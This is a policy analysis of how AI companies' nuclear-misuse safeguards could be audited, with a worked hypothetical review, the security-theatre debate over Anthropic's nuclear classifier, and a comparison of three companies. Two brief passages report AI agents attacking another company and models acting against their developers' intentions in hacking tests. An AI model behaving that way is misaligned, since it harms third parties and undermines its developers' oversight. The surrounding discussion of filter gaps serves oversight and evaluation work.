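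Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, released a second proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, in November 2026. Targeted News Service carries his press release of 17 November. Kelly (2026) wants NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies to agree on a common hazard scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level.

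This scale is based on how the Energy Department categorises nuclear hazards. The department sorts its nuclear facilities by how far serious harm from an accident could reach if the safety systems failed: beyond the site, across the site, or only the immediate area. It then decides what protection each facility needs. An equivalent AI scale would rank a model by what it can do with its safeguards off, so a company couldn't get a lower rating by citing its filters.

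The comparison is limited because officials can measure how much plutonium a building holds, but nobody has an equally reliable measure of how much a model helps with weapon design. Six months is very little time to develop one, and the agencies would also have to decide how much of the nuclear part they could publish. Kelly's single heading for weapons of mass destruction has the same problem as the combined categories in company frameworks, unless each type of weapon gets its own rating.

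His plan for enforcement is stronger. Federal examiners would work inside the companies with full access to facilities and models, much as inspectors do at nuclear power plants. They would check safeguards against a scale that other agencies set. Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists also separates setting the standard from checking compliance, for a similar reason. Government-paid examiners would also have less reason than contractors to please the company. His plan doesn't bind anyone yet, and the examiners would need clearances and weapons training before they could judge a nuclear filter.

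Other federal proposals would help less with nuclear weapons, or could even weaken state audits:

- Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would make National Security Agency reviews mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that they would examine help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so the bill should name nuclear weapons too.
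- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's outline of 19 November would keep state laws that give more protection. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that her version adds audits of AI systems that help build new models, which is a different risk.
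- A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.

Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicts that divided government will leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A nuclear review in 2027 will therefore probably depend on the company's consent.

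### What each reviewer can check

Much of what can go wrong with a nuclear filter is unrelated to nuclear weapons, and an ordinary auditor with good access can find it. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can't replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and the clearances, and he is right when the review requires judging weapons information.

To check that the filter in use is the one that was tested, the auditor compares the fingerprints of the filter, its settings and the model on live servers with those of the tested version. If 2% of servers were running something else, a random sample of about 150 servers would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

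To check whether the filter covers every product, the auditor should compare the filter's log with an independent record, such as billing, because the log omits any requests that never reached the filter. If a service charged customers for 4 million requests but the log contains only 3.9 million, the company should explain the missing 100,000.

Time stamps show whether staff respond to flagged conversations and how quickly, because they record when the filter flagged a conversation, when somebody opened it and when the company acted. The slowest tenth of cases is more informative than the average, which can hide a few serious flags that waited for weeks among hundreds that staff cleared in minutes.

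The auditor can use company records to check whether the filter has changed since the test. The records should contain every change, who approved it and whether anyone tested the filter again. The auditor can also compare incidents in these records with what the company told regulators, and check who is exempt from the filters.

The auditor can also examine protection against theft. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported that the leading AI companies are at or just below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale. That report relies on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, so an auditor's own inspection would be valuable.

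Most of this work requires no access to nuclear secrets. But some flagged conversations may contain Restricted Data, so it is safer for the auditor to work from time stamps, labels and case numbers and leave the text to someone with a clearance. The auditor can also confirm, without reading NNSA's risk indicators, that the company used the latest version.

The auditor can't tell whether the filter looks for the right things. The filter could run on every server, flag every topic on its list and still miss the information a weapons team most needs. Only a reviewer with a security clearance can compare the indicators and test questions with what governments know about weapon design, decide whether an answer would help a weapons team, and judge whether company staff were right to dismiss an odd series of engineering questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies are uncertain about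 which safeguards to build because nuclear information is so sensitive. An auditor therefore can't simply compare one company's filter with normal industry practice.

Specialists with security clearances who test a copy of the filter in a secure room may never learn that a product manager switched off the deployed filter for a large customer.

### One release, two reports

A hypothetical example shows why the two reviews must be joined. A company plans to release Model Y in March 2027 with a filter that flags worrying nuclear conversations for staff to read. Before the release, the company and both reviewers agree that the safeguard will pass if staff read at least 80% of such conversations within two days, in every product. They also record the fingerprints of the model, the filter and its settings.

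The cleared reviewers come from a weapons laboratory that did not work on the filter. They read NNSA's indicators, find that one important subject is missing, and have the company add it. Then they write 400 new worrying conversations and run them through a copy of the complete system. The system correctly flags 372, or 93%.

Meanwhile the auditor examines the live system during a limited early release in February. Staff read 90% of flags within two days, which also looks good. But the live filter's fingerprint doesn't match that of the version the laboratory tested, because the company raised the filter's threshold in January to reduce false alarms. The laboratory has therefore tested a setting that no customer uses. When it repeats the test with the live setting, the system flags only 340 of the 400 conversations, or 85%. Billing records also show that 6% of the traffic comes through a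 partner's service where the filter doesn't run.

The reviewers can now estimate what share of worrying conversations staff would read in time. If these conversations are spread across the products like ordinary traffic, the share is 94% × 85% × 90%, or about 72%. That estimate is too generous because a proliferator can choose the partner's service, which has no filter. On the other products, the share is 76.5%. The release fails, although the laboratory's first result and the auditor's response times each looked satisfactory on their own.

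The company restores the old threshold and adds the filter to the partner's service. Staff now have more conversations to read, so the auditor measures response times for another two weeks and finds that staff read 88% of flags within two days. With a detection rate of 93%, the new figure is 93% × 88%, or about 82%. Because the test used only 400 conversations, the true detection rate could be as low as 90%, which would lower the figure to about 79%. The joint report should therefore describe the result as a narrow pass.

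| Finding | Established by | Entry in the joint report |
|---|---|---|
| The indicators cover the main dangers | Cleared reviewers | Yes, after one addition |
| Share of worrying conversations flagged | Cleared reviewers | 93% of 400 |
| The tested filter is the live one | Auditor | Yes, after the company restored the setting |
| Products covered | Auditor | All, after one repair |
| Flags read within two days | Auditor | 88% |
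| Worrying conversations read in time | Both | About 82%; pass mark 80%, margin of error reaches 79% |

The calculation assumes that staff open dangerous flags as quickly as ordinary ones, which the auditor can test by planting some dangerous ones. It also treats each conversation separately. A group that needs many answers would give staff more chances to notice it, unless the filter misses all its questions for the same reason.

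If classification officials refuse to make the 93% figure public, the auditor can give the unclassified figures to the cleared reviewers, who do the multiplication themselves and ask permission to publish only whether the release passed. Each reviewer signs for their own findings, and the joint result applies only to the versions whose fingerprints are in the report. If the auditor later finds a different filter on the live servers, the result lapses until the laboratory has tested the new filter.

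## Judging whether a measure is substantive or reputational

Nobody has published a joint review of a real nuclear filter like the one imagined for Model Y, so outsiders have to judge from indirect evidence whether a company's measure makes nuclear misuse harder or mainly makes the company look responsible. Most of the argument has been about Anthropic's nuclear classifier, and Matthew Gault's WIRED article of 20 October 2025 sets out the main positions.

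### The charge of security theatre

Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Heidy Khlaaf applied the term to the classifier, and the AI Now Institute reports that she also called Anthropic's promise a magic trick. Even if she is wrong that a model without nuclear secrets has nothing to filter, she could be right about the publicity, because a company that announces a filter built with the US nuclear weapons agency also tells customers and investors that its product is powerful enough to need one.

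*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives the fullest version of the criticism. It argues that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red teaming" from safety engineering but left out the discipline that gave them meaning. The paper is mainly about military uses of AI and predates Anthropic's announcement of the classifier by a few months.

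Their model of that discipline is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the likelihood and harm of an accident, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit equal to the ordinary risks of daily life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. An engineer can check whether a reactor meets that limit, even if people disagree about the number.

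Nobody has set such a limit for AI, so companies in effect choose their own. This criticism applies well to the classifier, because Anthropic reported a detection rate of 94.8% but no outside body had said what rate would be enough. Khlaaf and Myers West include a table of safety integrity levels, which engineers use to grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. At the lowest level a system may fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful test prompts, which would put it in the lowest grade. The comparison is rough, because the classifier is one of several layers and attackers choose their prompts, whereas machines fail by accident. But it does show that 94.8%, which sounds high, would be a modest rate in another industry.

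Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that safety vocabulary can mislead officials into approving systems that have only a "veneer of safety". NNSA's work with Anthropic could easily cause this confusion. Axios reported that NNSA and Anthropic had been looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret environments. A filter that catches would-be proliferators is not evidence that Claude gives a weapons scientist correct answers, but an official who hears only that "NNSA tested Claude" might think the tests showed this.

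In comments relayed by the AI Now Institute about a later Anthropic announcement, Khlaaf also complained that the company had always concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The same article lists fraud, attempts to write malware and the theft of Mexican government data among the ways people have misused Claude. This complaint is the weakest part of her case because it would need evidence that the nuclear project took staff or money from other safeguards, and Anthropic doesn't publish a budget that could show this. The company has also reported acting against cyberattacks and surveillance, so it has not ignored present misuse.

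### The case for preparing early

In its defence, Anthropic says that nuclear conversations are "rare but high-stakes" and that a company can take useful steps now, before models become more capable. People outside AI companies are also concerned about proliferation. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, list increased proliferation and nuclear terrorism among the risks of commercial innovation.

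The argument from cost can be illustrated with a filter that costs $2 million a year. If a terrorist nuclear explosion would do $1 trillion of damage, the filter pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an explosion by at least two in a million. Both figures are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similarly tiny threshold.

But this calculation would justify a useless filter just as easily, because nobody can measure a change of two in a million. It is a good reason to build a filter and then test it, but it can't show that a particular filter works. It also leaves out other uses of the money. If lack of material is what stops most groups, $2 million spent on guarding plutonium might reduce the risk more.

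Timing gives the defenders a better argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to ask what evidence would support or challenge a claimed risk, and whether it would arrive in time to change course. In the nuclear case, conclusive evidence might not arrive until a weapons programme had already received help from AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work, but that doesn't affect the point about timing.

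The partnership may also have been useful apart from the filter. At a February 2026 meeting on nuclear weapons and AI, participants repeatedly observed that policymakers don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that AI developers don't understand nuclear operations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, lists regular channels between developers, government and the national laboratories as one remedy. The participants were mostly discussing AI in nuclear command systems, but NNSA and Anthropic had already opened such a channel, which they could use if a future model turned out to be dangerous.

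### What outsiders would need to see

Oliver Stephenson took a position between these two in Gault's article. He thought it was prudent to prepare for more capable models, but that too little was public for an outsider to judge what the filter achieved. *Converging Risks*, which he helped produce, recommends that government agencies be able to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. NNSA can do some of this for Claude, but its findings are secret, so the public has to rely on assurances from both Anthropic and NNSA.

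Khlaaf asked for specific evidence in a separate dispute over a cybersecurity system that Anthropic had decided not to release publicly. Henry Ajder, a British adviser on AI, said he didn't see the announcement as security theatre and that the claims appeared to be substantial. According to an article relayed by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing tools.

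Anthropic reported false positives for its nuclear classifier, though from a test too small to measure the rate. It published no comparison with a simpler tool, but it could easily make one by running the same test prompts through a list of nuclear keywords. If the list caught 90% of the harmful prompts but wrongly flagged half of the innocent ones, the classifier's main contribution would be flagging fewer innocent prompts. If the list did nearly as well as the classifier on both counts, the test would show little benefit from a year of work with NNSA.

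### How a measure can help a reputation and still work

Anthropic stood to gain from the NNSA work. In 2024 Axios described the tests as paving the way for similar partnerships with other agencies, and the classifier launched in August 2025, while AI companies were offering the government their models at deep discounts. None of this shows that the classifier is ineffective, since a company can build a working safeguard for commercial or reputational reasons.

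That example depends on the inspectors, however. If customers saw only a notice the owner had written, he could save money by writing the notice and skipping the cleaning. Concern for reputation improves a safeguard when outsiders can check it; otherwise, a company gets most of the reward just by announcing the safeguard. Outsiders can check very little about a nuclear filter, so Anthropic's commercial motive is a reason to ask for more evidence, but not to assume the worst.

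Publicity can even be part of how a filter works, because someone who reads that Claude flags worrying nuclear conversations may decide not to try. If he goes back to the library, the announcement has slowed him down. If he downloads an open-weight model instead, Claude is less likely to be misused, but the overall danger may be no lower. It would be wrong to call that failure "theatre", because the filter would be working as intended even though it achieved very little.

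### What companies did with earlier promises

Companies' past behaviour gives some idea of how likely they are to keep a promise. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment was to have staff and outsiders red team their models for risks that included nuclear threats.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the company itself had disclosed by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

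| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 53.3% |
| Highest scores | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3% |
| Lowest score | Apple 13.3% |
| Red teaming that covers every listed risk | 2 of 16 companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 companies (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| Protecting model weights | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |

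For a nuclear reviewer, the most relevant result is the one on red teaming. Sixteen companies promised to test for a list of risks that included nuclear threats, and 14 of them had not published enough to show that they had covered the list. The low scores for protecting weights matter too, for any claim that covers theft. (Wang and colleagues also give that average as 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7% it can't be higher than about 21%.)

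A missing point doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose details of its security. Some of the sixteen companies also do little model development of their own. But the scoring was lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Similarly, the red-teaming points for OpenAI and Anthropic show that they documented tests on every listed risk, but not that the tests were thorough.

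Transparency ratings have a similar limit. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores the company on a list of indicators. Anthropic gets a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, for instance, whether or not its methods are good. A low rating is a useful warning, but a reviewer can't learn from a high one whether a nuclear filter prevents misuse.

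Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's business and allow public verification, perhaps through a report six months later. Anthropic's promise to share its approach to the classifier would have been easy to follow up in this way. A report in February 2026 could have named the companies that received the material and those that used it.

### Signs of substance

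A promise costs little, so it is better to look for things that a company would be unlikely to do only for show.

| Sign | Why it helps | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A stated threat | Critics can show that the measure fails to stop it | The attacker, the task and the acceptable risk, in writing |
| A result that could have been unfavourable | A test that nobody can fail is no evidence | A pass mark set before the test, and the failures |
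| A cost | A company has less reason to pay for a measure that it doesn't believe in | A delayed release, lost customers or staff hours |
| A change after a finding | Someone read the result and acted on it | Dated records of the finding, the repair and the retest |
| Coverage of later models | Most of the publicity goes to the first version | A list of the models covered, with dates |
| Survival after the partnership or publicity ends | The company keeps paying when it gets less credit | Monthly counts of conversations checked |
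| Use by rivals | Competitors have judged it worth their own money | The names of the adopters and their products |

None of these signs is conclusive. A company can spend heavily on a bad filter, and rivals may copy a measure to get the same publicity. Several signs together are harder to explain as public relations, particularly if some of them embarrassed the company.

AI companies have made sacrifices of this kind to address other risks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's greater caution to an attack by its own agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its Astra model might reach the highest level of hacking risk in its framework. The announcement may well have helped OpenAI look responsible, but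 the pause delayed valuable work.

Anthropic published an unwelcome finding of its own in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. After incidents in its hacking tests, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by models acting against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". No company is publicly known to have delayed a model, or raised a published risk estimate, because of a nuclear finding. That may be because testers found nothing serious, because the results are secret, or because hardly anyone has tested.

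### Three companies compared

The table applies these signs to the nuclear classifier, to OpenAI's nuclear tests of o1 and to xAI's decision not to test Grok 4 for nuclear risk. "Unknown" means public evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Sign | Anthropic's classifier | OpenAI's tests of o1 | xAI and Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated threat | Partly: weapons development, but no particular attacker | Yes: risk levels specified who would be helped and how much | No: a general concern with weapons of mass destruction |
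| Possible unfavourable result | Partly: published its misses, but no pass mark | Yes: published 10 Medium ratings | No: no test |
| Cost | Unknown: staff time, no known delay | Unknown: staff and specialists' time, no known delay | None known |
| Change after a finding | Yes, during development | Unknown | No finding to act on |
| Later models | Unknown | Unknown for current models | Unknown |
| Survival | Unknown since February 2026 | Doubtful: OpenAI dropped its nuclear threshold in 2025 | Not applicable |
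| Use by rivals | None known | Unknown | Not applicable |

The pattern in each column is more useful than the total number of marks, which would be misleading because the signs differ in importance and a company can't control what its rivals do.

OpenAI was the most candid of the three about a particular model, including what it couldn't test. Since then it has made nuclear risk a smaller part of its work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and Europe, states that it builds safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats. The framework divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk into three tiers, but describes only biological and chemical threats in the upper two. Its stated reasons are that there are physical barriers to making a nuclear weapon and that nobody can fully study nuclear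 weapons development outside a classified setting.

Both reasons are true, but the second is a weak excuse for having no nuclear tier. Anthropic had its model tested in a classified setting in 2024, so a company can arrange such testing if the government is willing. OpenAI promises to continue its research on nuclear threats and to consult national security officials about how to assess them. The first thing to ask OpenAI for would be results from that work, with dates.

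xAI's reliance on existing controls resembles OpenAI's argument about physical barriers, without the testing that OpenAI did first. Nobody could accuse xAI of nuclear theatre, since it made no nuclear measure to advertise. This is a useful reminder that the theatre charge can only hurt companies that announce something. If critics punished announcements more than inaction, a company could avoid the criticism by doing nothing.

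Nearly all the evidence that Anthropic's classifier is substantive comes from its first few months. A project purely for show would hardly have needed repeated corrections after NNSA's comments, and a company seeking only good publicity would have had little reason to disclose the false positives during the Middle East news. Khlaaf's charge is therefore too strong if it means that Anthropic built nothing real. But the public record would look the same if Anthropic had quietly switched the classifier off after six months.

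The February 2026 ban makes it possible to test this, because goodwill in Washington was worth less to Anthropic afterward, at least for a time. Anthropic can run the classifier without NNSA, although it would presumably get no new indicators if the partnership had ended. If the number of conversations the classifier checked each month held steady or rose through the spring and summer of 2026, Anthropic probably wanted the classifier for its own sake. A sharp fall in March would support the critics' view, unless the company had replaced the classifier with something better. Anthropic could easily publish these counts, since they contain no nuclear secrets or user data.

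### Whether other companies adopted the classifier

No other company is publicly known to use Anthropic's classifier or a copy of it. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but Anthropic promised only to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, as a blueprint that other developers could use "in partnership with NNSA". A rival would still need its own arrangement with the agency, and might have to build and test its own filter.

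Five months after the offer, the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 research update mentioned classifiers that flag keywords as one option for companies, and linked to Anthropic's account. It also mentioned removing information from models and having the nuclear industry protect its sensitive information better. It named no member that had adopted a nuclear classifier. The newsroom on the Forum's nuclear work page lists only the Axios article on the classifier's launch. Because the Forum publishes such material only after careful review, a member could have adopted the classifier without a public announcement.

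Adoption of a nuclear filter looks unlikely at OpenAI given its framework, although the word "principally" in that framework leaves room for one. The question is open for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

If no rival has adopted the filter, it may be because they concluded that the risk is too small to justify the work, which would support Khlaaf. They may instead have wanted the indicators but failed to get an agreement with NNSA, which would not be evidence about the filter's value. The approach may also not have suited the Forum's focus on theft and sabotage, because a filter for those would need to recognise questions about guards, building layouts and transport schedules rather than weapon design. NNSA could narrow down the explanations by announcing how many companies have asked for its indicators and how many have received them, without revealing what the indicators contain.
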